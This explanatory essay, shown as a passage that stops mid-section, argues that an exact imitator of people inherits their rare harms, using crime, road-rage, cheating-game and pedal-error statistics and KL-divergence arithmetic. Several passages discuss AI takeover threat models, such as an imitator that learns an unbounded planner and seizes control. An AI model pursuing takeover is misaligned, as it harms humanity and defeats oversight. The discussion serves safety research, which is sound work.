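# Why a faithful imitator of people reproduces their rare harmful behavior

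## What an imitator copies and what it would mean for it to be bounded

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of someone else acting. The person or population in the recordings is the demonstrator, and the trained system is the imitator. Engineers use the method for robot arms, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, and Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe large-scale robot control as relying mainly on it. The first stage of building a language model is also imitation learning, since the model learns to predict, word by word, text that people wrote.

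An exact copy of human behavior includes the rare occasions on which people attack, cheat or panic, so likeness to people does not by itself limit harm. Imitation is still attractive partly for safety, because it avoids the need to write down a goal for the machine. Writing a goal down is hard, and a machine that pursues a badly written one may do things nobody foresaw. Also, most people, most of the time, do nothing terrible.

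### What behavior cloning keeps

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It must use probabilities because the same person does different things in the same situation. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. Its probability is the probability of the first situation multiplied, at each step, by the probability of the action taken and the probability that the next situation follows.

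Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, searches for the policy that would have made the recorded trajectories most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) derives the training objective in two steps. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the opening situation and for the world's responses then drop out, because they do not depend on the policy. What remains is an instruction to choose the policy π that maximizes

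sum over all recorded pairs (s, a) of log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s.

Suppose the recordings show a driver approaching an amber light 1,000 times, braking 990 times and speeding up ten times. If nothing restricts the form of the policy, the best-scoring one brakes with probability 99% and speeds up with probability 1%. A policy that never sped up would get the worst possible score, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. (In technical terms, behavior cloning minimizes the forward KL divergence, a measure of mismatch averaged over what the demonstrator does.) The sum gives each of the ten cases the same weight as each of the other 990, and nothing in it marks them as bad driving. It has no term for a situation that never occurs in the recordings, so any behavior there scores equally well.

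### From likeness to harm

The objection to safety by imitation can be set out as follows.

1. In every situation, a perfect imitator gives each action the same probability as the demonstrator does.
2. Two policies that agree in this way, starting from the same situations in the same world, give every trajectory the same probability. They therefore give the same probability to every event, an event being any set of trajectories, such as all those in which someone dies.
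3. People sometimes do serious harm, so some harmful events have a probability above zero when people act.
4. A perfect imitator of people therefore sometimes does serious harm, and does it as often as they do.

Step 2 follows from 1 by arithmetic, because equal factors make equal products. Few people would deny 3, although the rates vary a great deal from one harm to another. The conclusion is modest, because it makes the imitator no worse than a person in any one decision. But the imitator can make far more decisions. A person who does a terrible thing in one decision out of a million may never make enough decisions to do it, while software that runs in many copies and makes ten million such decisions a day would do it about ten times a day.

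Likeness to people is still some evidence of safety. People are the safest general-purpose agents anyone has experience of. Billions of them have access to knives and cars, and nearly all of them will hurt nobody today. Someone who knew only that a new system behaved like a person would be right to expect it to hurt nobody on a given day. In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discusses a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. Christiano writes that its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not devise an elaborate plot to take over the world unless its user would.

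Cohen and Hutter (2025) take this argument furthest in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, and one that seized control and then let humanity die out would be easy to tell apart from them on both counts. They contrast this with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as it can and so pushes it toward competence, whether or not the result looks human.

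How reassuring this is depends on the type of limit. A bound on kind limits what can happen at all. For example, a babysitter cannot lift a car. A bound on rate limits how often something happens, such as a babysitter falling asleep on the job. An exact imitator inherits the human bound on kind, because anything no person could do has probability zero for the imitator too. For anything people can do, the only bound is the rate at which they do it. Christiano's phrase sounds like a bound on kind, but "wouldn't" also covers many things a person could do but seldom does, and for those the accurate promise is that the imitator does them as seldom as the person. Cohen and Hutter's "very few" is also a rate. Their claim covers only extinction, not fraud, assault or reckless overtaking, which are well within the range of human behavior.

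How often people do harm depends in turn on their circumstances. Ramming another car in ordinary traffic is a rare reaction to a common situation. Swerving into the oncoming lane when a deer jumps out is dangerous too, but it may be a common reaction to a rare situation. The overall frequency of a harm is the frequency of the situation multiplied by the frequency of the reaction, so a one-in-a-million harm can come from a rare situation or a rare reaction. The two look alike in the demonstrator's life, but the difference matters when the imitator works somewhere else. If the imitator meets a situation once in a hundred decisions that people meet once in a million, the harm becomes ten thousand times as frequent, even though the policy is still a perfect copy. Premise 2 therefore holds only for the same situations in the same world.

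Power over others may be a situation of this sort. In the online post *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen had earlier proposed recording a household of people at a computer, learning their joint policy and running many fast copies of it, perhaps enough to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. The commenter shminux objected that people are fairly benign while they have little power compared with others and quickly stop being so in unusual cases. A large group of fast copies would be a very unusual case. Wei Dai shared the concern. The same doubt applies to Cohen and Hutter's claim that no human has ever controlled all of humanity. Nobody has had the opportunity, so the historical record cannot show how many people would take it. Cohen and Hutter also claim that few people with such control would choose to accept extinction. This is plausible but rests on judgment about people in a position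 that no one has occupied.

### When the copy is only close

No real imitator satisfies premise 1 exactly, and it is tempting to think that a very good copy must have very nearly the human rate of everything. It need not. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. A distance of 0.01 is an impressive result: on any score that runs from 0 to 1, the imitator's average then lies within 0.01 of the demonstrator's. Now take an event that people bring about once in a million times. All that the distance guarantees is that the imitator's probability is at most

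0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001,

or about 1%. That is ten thousand times the human rate. The guarantee is equally consistent with an imitator that never does the thing at all.

The training score also gives little warning, because an excess of that size lowers the average log-probability per decision by only about 0.01 (using natural logarithms). Direct testing can catch a rate of 1%, since 300 trials without the event would make that rate unlikely. A rate of one in ten thousand is still a hundred times the human rate, but ruling it out with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without the event, and those trials have to include the situations in which the harm occurs. Small errors also add up over a sequence of actions, so an average mismatch of 0.0001 in the choice of each action can grow to 0.01 over a hundred steps.

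Average scores can mislead even about everyday performance. Park and Levine trained simulated robot arms by behavior cloning on scripted demonstrations designed to resemble human ones. On two tasks, the robots' success rate generally held steady or improved while their error on held-out demonstrations grew. When that error was lowest, the robots succeeded substantially less often than they did at the end of training. The squared distance between generated and recorded actions tracked success more closely, but it leveled off while success kept rising. These experiments measured ordinary success at handling objects. A one-in-a-million harm contributes far less to any average, so there is little reason to expect an average to track it any better.

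Developers of language models also rely on average closeness. After the predictive stage, they often train the model for reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original predictive model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that closeness to a predictive copy of a trusted policy does not reliably control what the trained system does. Safety calls for a separate limit on the probability of each dangerous event. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2022) proved such a limit in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for an imitator that can still ask its demonstrator for help.

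### Failures the demonstrator would not have had

An imperfect imitator can do harm by copying a person's harmful behavior, which is an inherited failure, or by failing to copy what the person would have done, which is an approximation error. For example, a teenager who learned to cook by watching a parent may inherit the parent's habit of sometimes walking away from a pan of hot oil. If the oil catches fire, the teenager, who has never seen this happen, may make an approximation error by throwing water on it when the parent would have put the lid on.

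The example also shows how one error leads to another. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that a robot's early mistake can take it into states the demonstrator rarely visited, where another mistake is more likely. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that expert demonstrations seldom cover the failures and recoveries a robot meets in use. The same effect appears in theory. For a world with S possible situations, runs of H steps and N recorded runs, *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning* gives a ceiling on the imitator's expected shortfall in reward that is proportional to S × H² / N, up to a maximum proportional to H. In the range where that formula applies, doubling the recordings halves the ceiling, and doubling the length of the task quadruples it. Because the shortfall is measured against the demonstrator, reducing it to zero only brings the imitator up to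 the demonstrator's level, so it would still occasionally leave the oil unattended.

More data does not cure every approximation error, either. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile down the other 5%. The robot can fail in the same way, but it needs ten seconds to stack the blocks successfully. Under many natural definitions of the best imitation, the robot should fail every time. Measured by total variation distance, for example, slow stacking is at distance 1 from the person's behavior because the two have no overlap, while constant failure is at distance 0.95 because it overlaps with the person's 5%. Any single collapse looks human, but this person would practically never produce a hundred in a row. Christiano concludes that when the imitator cannot match its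 target, "the agent won't do anything I wouldn't do" is not guaranteed, and is not even desirable, since the useful behavior, slow and successful stacking, is something the person never does.

In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen replied that a good enough predictor will learn any human ability it is capable of learning, and that wanting the robot simply to get the task done amounts to wishing for a safe general AI. That is fair when the imitator is capable of everything the demonstrator can do. The blocks example is about cases where it isn't, such as when the robot's arm is slow and more demonstrations won't make it faster.

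Missing knowledge has the same effect as a slow arm. A pharmacist who remembers a regular customer's allergies does not ask about them. An imitator trained on the pharmacist's conversations does not ask either, even though it doesn't know the allergies. The online essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* explains that the imitator in effect guesses the missing fact and then acts with the confidence of someone who knew it. The imitator may copy the pharmacist's manner flawlessly, and nothing in the conversation shows that anything is wrong.

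In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger raises a more speculative worry. People plan, so a system that predicts their decisions well will probably contain something like a planner. But it may learn a slightly wrong one, such as a planner without the human limits on how far ahead to look or how much to want. Cohen answered that the recordings would rule this out, because unlimited planners would try to take over the world and the people in the recordings do not. Krueger called this a very good argument, but suggested that a neural network might learn in jumps, first planning in general and later the human limits, and be dangerous in between. Neither had experimental evidence. If Krueger is right, the imitator's safety depends heavily on when training stops, and an imitator stopped too early could already have a very good average score.

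## How often people attack, cheat and panic

Premise 3 of the argument against safety by imitation is that people sometimes do serious harm. A single murder is enough to make it true, so we can conclude little from it. An imitator's behavior depends on how often people do each kind of harm, and on whether a few people do it often or many people do it rarely. The evidence shows different patterns for violence, cheating and panic.

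### Violence and aggressive driving

Most people never commit a violent crime, and a few commit many. Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden, because researchers there can link official registers through each resident's identity number. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions*, followed 2,393,765 people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. They counted convictions from 1973 to 2004 for offenses ranging from threats and assault to arson and homicide, but excluded sexual offenses. Of the people they followed, 93,642 (3.9%) had at least one conviction. The 24,342 people with three or more (1.0%) had 63.2% of all the convictions. The 2,812 people with at least eleven, about one person in 850, had a fifth of them.

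People differ a great deal in how likely they are to be convicted of violence. If the same 234,383 convictions had been spread at random across the population, about 9% of people would have had at least one, and only about 350 people would have had three or more. The actual number with three or more was about 70 times that. Part of the difference may come from the first conviction itself, which can make someone lose a job and attract police attention.

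Convictions also don't capture every violent act. A man who hits his wife for years counts as a non-offender if nobody reports him. Falk and colleagues accept this and argue that official figures are only a rough guide to actual violence. They add that violence may be less concentrated in societies more violent than Sweden. The exact figure of 63% is therefore best read as specific to Sweden, but violence would be spread almost evenly only if people without convictions committed an enormous amount of it undetected.

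Milder aggression is close to universal. Steinbach, Kasha and colleagues (2025), in *Aggressive Driving and Road Rage*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,020 American drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a nonprofit research organization. In the survey, 96% reported at least one aggressive behavior in the previous year. The list of behaviors was broad and included glaring at another driver and passing someone in the slow lane, as well as speeding up when a light is about to turn red, which 82% reported.

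In the same survey, 11% of drivers had behaved violently over the course of a year. That category is broad, since it includes following another driver to confront them, which 8% had done. Six percent had got out of the car to confront someone, 4% had forced another vehicle off the road, and 3% had bumped one on purpose. The rate per trip is far lower. If each driver makes 500 trips a year, and each of the 3% bumped another vehicle twice, it happened on about one trip in 8,000.

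People may well underreport their own harmful behavior. In the survey, 4% of drivers said they had forced someone off the road, while 15% said another driver had done it to them. A few drivers may do it to several people each, some may not admit it, or some people may mistake a careless lane change for a deliberate one. The survey data don't show which of these explains the gap.

Aggressive driving also depends on circumstances, more than one would expect from the Swedish figures. Before the survey, Steinbach and colleagues held focus groups with 53 drivers who admitted to aggressive driving or road rage. These drivers felt that they could generally cope with anger unless something "triggered" them. Parents described driving more carefully with their children in the car. In the survey, the strongest predictor of frequent aggression was how aggressively other people in the area drove. But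 the same respondents reported both their own aggression and other people's, and aggressive drivers may provoke more aggression or notice more of it. If the effect is real, an imitator trained in one city would learn how aggressively people drive there and drive the same way in other cities.

### Cheating when nobody can check

Most successful cheating leaves no record, so economists and psychologists study it with games in which nobody can catch a liar. In the experiment that Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) introduced, a participant rolls a die in private and is paid according to the number they report. A common version pays one dollar for each point on the die. In a simpler version, the participant flips a coin and wins a prize for reporting a particular side. No single report proves a lie, because anyone can honestly roll a six. But in a large group, researchers can estimate the amount of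 lying from how far the number of high-paying reports exceeds what chance predicts.

For the coin, the arithmetic is short. Half the participants really win. If a share p of the losers lie, the share of all participants who report a win is

0.5 + 0.5 × p.

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined experiments covering 44,050 choices, including 163 coin-flip and 129 die-roll experiments. On average, 66% of participants in the coin-flip experiments reported a win. Honest reports would average about 50%, so roughly three in ten of the people who lost lied about it.

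Die-roll experiments need a different method, because people can lie by various amounts. Nobody has a reason to claim a one falsely. About 17% of participants should roll a one, so if only 8% report it, about half of those who rolled it must have claimed something better. Gerlach and colleagues estimated this way that 52% of participants lied in die-roll experiments. They treat this as an upper limit, because people who roll a one have the most to gain from lying.

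Far fewer people cheat as much as they can. The average claim in the die-roll experiments was equivalent to $4.24, which is $0.74 more than an honest group would average. Someone who always claims a six gains an average of $2.50 over an honest roller, so at most about 30% of participants could have been claiming a six whatever they rolled. The actual share was lower, because many people told smaller lies that also raised the average. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) found that in almost every experiment with six possible outcomes, people reported the second-best outcome more often than would be expected by chance.

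Their own collection covers 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It shares many experiments with the other collection, so the two do not independently confirm each other. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a game that pays at most a dollar and would pay honest people 50 cents on average, they took home about 62 cents. Raising the potential gain 500-fold, from a few cents to $50, made almost no difference.

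That last result is surprising, but fifty dollars is still a small sum, and these experiments don't show how many people would falsify accounts for a million. They do suggest that ordinary people will quite readily cheat a little when it is safe, and that most of them stop well short of the maximum. Abeler and colleagues report that behavior in these games correlates well with cheating outside the laboratory. However, Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias in almost all their measures, and 63% of their observations came from students.

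How often people lie also depends on the situation. In experiments with more than 1,600 participants, Abeler and colleagues found that people over-reported significantly less when the experimenter could see the true outcome. People also lied more when the lie was plausible. When the chance of the better outcome rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people lying to get it rose by almost 30 percentage points.

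It is less clear whether people cheat more because others do. In the earlier experiments that Gerlach and colleagues reviewed, participants cheated more after learning that other people had cheated. Abeler and colleagues shifted participants' beliefs about what others would report by more than 20 percentage points, but found no effect on the participants' own behavior. Some of the earlier experiments used an accomplice who appeared to cheat, while Abeler's participants only read about a possible experiment and imagined its results. Watching someone get away with cheating may influence people more than thinking strangers probably cheat.

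Lies in such reports look exactly like honest wins, so an engineer who wanted to remove them from an imitator's training data would not know which to remove. An imitator that learned from the reports alone would claim a win 66% of the time, and each claim would look normal.

### Panic and the wrong pedal

Panic in disasters is much rarer than films and news reports suggest. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli reviewed the research in *The Sociology of Panic* (2001) and found that most scholars, however they defined panic, agreed that it is statistically quite rare, usually involves only a handful of people, and is soon over. Mawson (2005) likewise describes mass panic as uncommon in combat, air raids and fires, where people more often help one another. The abstract of *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003) draws on more than five decades of research and calls human responses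 to disaster "overwhelmingly adaptive and positive".

A Swedish radio station once broadcast a fictitious news program about a nuclear plant accident that sent radioactive clouds over southern Sweden. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic, but a systematic survey of the population later found almost none. Quarantelli recounts that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the program, fewer than 1% had done anything in response, and nobody had fled.

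This only shows that people who don't believe in a danger don't run from it. Better evidence comes from real emergencies, such as a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a crush at a rock concert that killed 11. Norris Johnson studied both intensively and found that most people kept cooperating despite strong emotions. Those who died could not give their accounts, and they may have faced the worst conditions. Still, the studies are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear commonly turns a crowd into a mob.

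The disagreement is partly about what "panic" means. Some writers use the word for extreme and groundless fear, others for flight in which people abandon even their strongest obligations, as when parents leave small children behind. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, quotes a construction worker who escaped from the 34th floor of the World Trade Center's North Tower and remembered "a mass panic" on the stairs. A frightened crowd hurrying down a staircase fits the first meaning but not necessarily the second, and only the second is clearly a harm that an imitator should not copy.

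Individuals do fail under sudden stress, however, sometimes with terrible results. For example, a driver who means to brake may hit the accelerator instead. *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior Using Event Data Recorders* (2022) explains that this is so dangerous in an emergency because the driver wants to brake hard and therefore presses the wrong pedal hard. Unlike an assault or a lie, this error is made by people trying to do the right thing, so a faithful imitator can reproduce harmful behavior even when the people it imitates mean well.

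Estimates of how often drivers crash because of pedal errors depend heavily on how the crashes are counted. *Pedal Application Errors*, a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, estimated 15 such crashes a month but warned that this could be too low, which it probably was. Automotive Fleet's *Fleet Safety Video Tip* (2015) gives the agency's figure as about 16,000 a year, roughly 90 times as many. The US has more than 200 million licensed drivers, so even the higher figure means fewer than one driver in 10,000 has such a crash each year.

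Smith (2022), in *Pedal Misapplication*, estimated the rate of pedal errors from three kinds of record. Smith searched written accounts of crashes for telltale words and found a rate of about 0.2% of all crashes. Data recorders, which store a car's speed and pedal positions just before impact, showed the pattern of a pedal error in 4.3% of the crashes that Smith could analyze, but some of these may have been something else, because the recorders could not show what the driver had meant to do. In a study that filmed people during their daily driving, Smith could check the video and found a rate of 1.1%, though from a small number of cases.

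These figures are all shares of crashes. Estimating the chance that a driver in an emergency will hit the wrong pedal would also require a count of the emergencies in which drivers braked correctly and avoided a crash. The error depends partly on the driver. Driving-simulator studies that NHTSA (2012) summarizes found it more often in older drivers and in people with impaired executive function, the mental abilities used for planning and self-control. Circumstances also matter. The written accounts that Smith read repeatedly mention unexpected events and extreme stress, and a driver can go decades without meeting either at the wrong moment.

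A recording of such a crash shows an obstacle ahead and the driver pressing hard on the accelerator, but not that the driver meant to brake. Behavior cloning would therefore make an imitator slightly more likely to accelerate in that situation, even though a computer can't confuse the pedals the way a person does.

### Few people or few situations

Suppose 1,000 people have 1,000 disputes each, and 100 of these million disputes end in an attack, an overall rate of 0.01%. One person might attack in 10% of their disputes while the other 999 never attack. Or each person might have one dispute of an unusual kind, such as when a stranger grabs their child, and a 10% chance of attacking in that dispute.

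Violence in Sweden comes mostly from a small group of people, while pressing the wrong pedal is probably closer to a rare mistake that any driver can make. Road rage seems to be a mixture of the two patterns. For the coin-flip game, nobody can tell from the group total which pattern holds, because three in ten losers would lie whether 30% of people always lied or everyone lied 30% of the time.

Now train an imitator on the pooled records of the population with one attacker. If it has no information about whose behavior it is predicting, the best it can do is average over everyone:

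(1/1,000) × 10% + (999/1,000) × 0% = 0.01%.

Suppose one person in a group of 1,000 attacks in one dispute in ten. A faithful imitator of the whole group attacks in one dispute in 10,000. In any single dispute, it is a thousand times less likely to attack than that person, but more likely to attack than any of the other 999.

Context can change this rate a great deal. Say the attacker makes a threat early in half of all disputes, and other people do so in 1%. Among a million disputes, the attacker's threats appear in 500 and other people's in 9,990. A dispute that contains a threat therefore has about a 4.8% chance of being the attacker's. If the attacker is equally likely to attack with or without a threat, the imitator should attack in about 0.48% of disputes that contain one, which is 48 times the average. If the context gives the attacker's name, the rate is the full 10%, a thousand times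 the average. The imitator is still accurate in both cases, because the context makes it more likely that the person it is imitating is the attacker.

An imitator's own past behavior can be a signal of this kind. Suppose two imitators each handle 1,000 disputes in a row, one without memory of earlier disputes and one with it. The imitator without memory has a 0.01% chance of attacking in each dispute, so about 9.5% of its runs contain an attack, usually just one. The imitator with memory behaves like a single person drawn from the population. Once it has attacked, its record fits only the attacker, and it attacks in 10% of disputes from then on. This happens in about one run in 1,000, with some 100 attacks in that run and none in the others. Both imitators average one attack per ten runs, but a tester who watched 300 runs of each would almost certainly see an attack by the one without memory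 and would have about a 74% chance of seeing none by the other.

The Swedish registers contain signals of this sort. During the study, 3.9% of the population had a conviction for violence. Of the people with one such conviction, 44% went on to another, rising to 68% of those with three and about 90% of those with eleven. Among people with eleven or more violent convictions, 59.7% had a hospital diagnosis of a substance use disorder, compared with 1.6% of matched people with none. These rates cover many years rather than single disputes, but a predictor with access to someone's history should still use it.

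If a few people do most of the harm, leaving them out of the training data can remove much of it. In the example with one attacker, this removes all of it. In Sweden, leaving out everyone with three or more convictions would remove 1% of the people and 63% of the convictions, but 86,215 convictions would remain among 69,300 people. When the harm comes from a rare situation, removing people achieves little, because nearly anyone might do harm in that situation. Removing the situation from the data is worse, because the imitator would then have no example of how to behave in it.

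Removing only the harmful acts is more promising, because the recordings would still contain the drivers who braked in time. But someone has to recognize each harmful act first. Smith needed pedal data and video of the driver to recognize pedal errors, and no one can recognize a lie about a coin flip.

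## The driver and the obstacle: mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives compared

An engineer could change the training objective instead of removing harmful acts from the recordings. The imitator would then learn what people usually do and drop what they rarely do, without anyone having to label the recordings. But such an objective selects behavior by frequency rather than harm, and it drops rare behavior only under certain conditions.

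The usual illustration is a driver and an obstacle. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses hypothetical expert racing drivers who sometimes steer left around an obstacle and sometimes right. The imitator is a Gaussian policy with fixed variance. It draws its steering angle from a bell curve of fixed width, and training can only move the center. Behavior cloning puts the center at the average of the recorded angles. If half the experts steer 20 degrees left and half 20 degrees right, the average is zero and the imitator drives into the obstacle, which none of the experts did.

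Each way around the obstacle is a mode, a cluster of similar behavior that is more common than the behavior around it. Ke and colleagues argue that one mode is enough for many tasks, so the objective should let the imitator settle on one. This might also help with rare harm, because the imitator could then ignore a harmful mode.

### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first. Write p(a) for the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in some situation, and q(a) for the probability that the imitator takes it. Then

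forward KL = sum over all actions of p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

reverse KL = sum over all actions of q(a) × ln(q(a) / p(a)).

Both are zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Forward KL averages over what people do. If people sometimes take an action that the imitator never takes, the ratio p(a) / q(a) is infinite for that action, and so is the forward KL. Reverse KL averages over what the imitator does, and it is infinite if the imitator ever does something that people never do.

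Behavior cloning minimizes forward KL. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so forward KL equals the sum of p(a) ln p(a) minus the sum of p(a) ln q(a). Training changes only q, the imitator's distribution, so it can lower forward KL only by raising the sum of p(a) ln q(a). That sum is the average log-probability that the imitator gives to the demonstrated actions, which behavior cloning maximizes. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) states this equivalence for the limit of infinite data.

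The choice of objective therefore affects which errors are penalized heavily. Suppose an imitator copies people perfectly except that, once in 1,000 decisions, it does something no person would do. Its forward KL is −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 nats, and its reverse KL is infinite. Forward KL gives a small penalty for rare inventions like this and a large one for omitting anything people do, including their failures, while reverse KL does the opposite.

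### What a rare harm costs

Suppose people do harm in a certain situation with probability 0.001. The table below gives the mismatch for imitators that do harm at various rates.

| Imitator's rate of harm | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.0010 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0036 | 0.0009 |
| 0.001 (exact copy) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0067 | 0.0141 |
| 0.1 | 0.0997 | 0.3666 |

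An imitator that never does the harm has infinite forward KL but a reverse KL of only ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats. Forward KL is infinite only when the imitator's rate of harm is exactly zero. An imitator that does the harm a hundred times less often than people has a forward KL of 0.0036 nats, which could easily be too small to notice among its other errors. Forward KL therefore rules out a complete absence of the harm but only weakly penalizes a model for getting the rate wrong.

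Both columns reach zero in the same row, where the copy is perfect. If the model can represent human behavior exactly and training finds the optimum, both objectives produce the same imitator, which does harm once in 1,000 decisions, as people do. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) likewise notes that behavior cloning and its main rivals all recover the expert's policy exactly at their optimum. Reverse KL penalizes dropping the rare harmful behavior only slightly, but dropping it never improves the score of an otherwise perfect copy. The objectives lead to different imitators only when something prevents a perfect copy, such as a limited model or limited data.

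### When the model cannot copy everything

Consider drivers stuck behind a slow truck on a bend. Let x be a car's sideways position in feet, measured from the center of its lane toward the oncoming lane. In 98% of cases the driver stays in the lane, and x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the other 2% the driver pulls out to overtake blind, and x follows a bell curve with mean 8 and the same standard deviation. If the lane is 12 feet wide and the car is 6 feet wide, a car at 3 to 5 feet straddles the center line, and a car beyond 6 feet is mostly in the oncoming lane.

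The imitator has to use a single bell curve, but training can adjust its center and width. Minimizing forward KL gives the curve the same mean and variance as the human data. The mean is 0.02 × 8 = 0.16. The variance is 1 + 0.98 × 0.02 × 8² = 2.25, so the standard deviation is 1.50. Minimizing reverse KL gives a curve very close to the one for drivers who stay in their lane.

| Position of the car | People | Imitator, forward KL | Imitator, reverse KL |
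|---|---|---|---|
| Straddling the line (3 to 5 feet) | 0.13% | 2.9% | 0.13% |
| Mostly in the oncoming lane (over 6 feet) | 1.95% | 0.005% | about 0.0000001% |

Although forward KL is a mode-covering objective, the imitator trained on it almost never overtakes blind, doing so about 1/390 as often as people do. But its curve has to widen to give the overtakers some probability, so it straddles the center line about 21 times as often as people do. The extra straddling is an approximation error, whereas blind overtaking would be inherited from people. The imitator trained on reverse KL avoids both failures.

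Minimizing reverse KL can also produce a harmful imitator. A curve around 8 has a reverse KL of 3.9 nats, far worse than the 0.02 nats of the curve around 0, but small changes to the curve around 8 do not improve it. A training run that starts near 8 can therefore get stuck there and produce an imitator that always overtakes blind. Ke and colleagues say that the way their driver goes around the obstacle would depend on where training starts as well as on how common each mode is.

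If the model could combine two bell curves, it could fit the human data exactly, and its best version under either objective would overtake blind 2% of the time. In this example, the imitator is safer than people because the model can use only one bell curve.

Ke and colleagues tested the idea on problems small enough to solve exactly. In one, the demonstrator chooses actions a and b equally often and never chooses c. The imitator has to follow one of three policies: always a, always b, or a blend that picks a and b with equal probability and c the rest of the time. They found that reverse KL was lowest for a policy that always picks the same action, and forward KL was lowest for the blend.

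Even if the blend picks c 80% of the time, its forward KL is ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. Always choosing a has infinite forward KL because it leaves out b. Minimizing forward KL therefore selects the blend, even though the demonstrator never chose c.

The other problem was a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the middle, which the demonstrator passed on either side. Minimizing reverse KL produced a policy that kept to one side, and minimizing forward KL produced one that went between the two routes. A learning algorithm that improved its policy gradually, instead of checking every possible policy, gave the same pattern. These results confirm the arithmetic, but they come from toy problems in which both modes were acceptable and neither was a rare harm.

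### Imitation with a discriminator

Behavior cloning needs only recordings. To minimize other measures of mismatch, researchers usually have the imitator practice in a simulator. The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. It repeats three steps:

1. The imitator acts in the simulator, which records each situation and action.
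2. A classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell the imitator's records from the demonstrator's.
3. The imitator practices by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for actions that the discriminator takes for the demonstrator's.

Ke and colleagues show that, apart from an extra term that rewards varied behavior, GAIL minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is the average of the KL divergences from the demonstrator's and the imitator's distributions to an equal mixture of the two. It never exceeds ln 2, so the penalty for omitting a behavior or inventing one is always finite. In the example of a harm that people do once in 1,000 decisions, the penalty for never doing it is only about 0.0003 nats. In Ke's toy problems, the Jensen-Shannon divergence usually favored the in-between policies, though less strongly than forward KL did.

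Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL; Fu et al., 2018) uses the same loop with a different reward. Fu and colleagues justified it as a form of maximum likelihood, which would mean minimizing forward KL, but Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that it minimizes reverse KL. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) explains that the two justifications agree only once the imitator matches the expert perfectly. Until then, they imply different updates to the imitator, so the theory behind a method can be a poor guide to how it treats rare behavior.

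In 2019, two groups compared these objectives on simulated robots. Ke and colleagues compared GAIL with their own reverse-KL method on six tasks. Reverse KL earned more reward on three tasks and about the same on the other three, but they had to mix in some of the task's true reward to make training reliable. The comparison also could not show what happens to a second mode, because the experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, each with a single way of doing the task.

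Ghasemipour and colleagues designed a cleaner comparison. They changed the reward in AIRL so that the algorithm would minimize forward KL, and called the result FAIRL. AIRL and FAIRL differ only in the direction of the KL divergence. Behavior cloning also uses forward KL, but it compares only actions in situations that the expert visited, while FAIRL also compares how often the expert and the imitator reach each situation.

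Ghasemipour and colleagues trained cloning, AIRL and FAIRL on four simulated robots with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, repeating each run with three random seeds. AIRL and FAIRL beat cloning by a wide margin every time. With four demonstrations on a four-legged robot, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. The advantage over cloning therefore came from matching the situations visited, not from the direction of the KL divergence. The researchers had also suspected that mode-seeking helps, but concluded that their results neither supported nor ruled this out, and that testing it would require experts with several modes.

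The case for mode-seeking imitation thus rested mostly on theory and toy problems, but it influenced later work. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites Ke's argument as one reason for using reverse KL.

### Newer policies and lost modes

The driver in the original example crashes because a single bell curve cannot represent two ways around an obstacle. Newer robot policies can represent several modes. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce a short series of actions. Different starting noise can lead to different modes, so researchers expected these policies to reproduce everything the demonstrator does.

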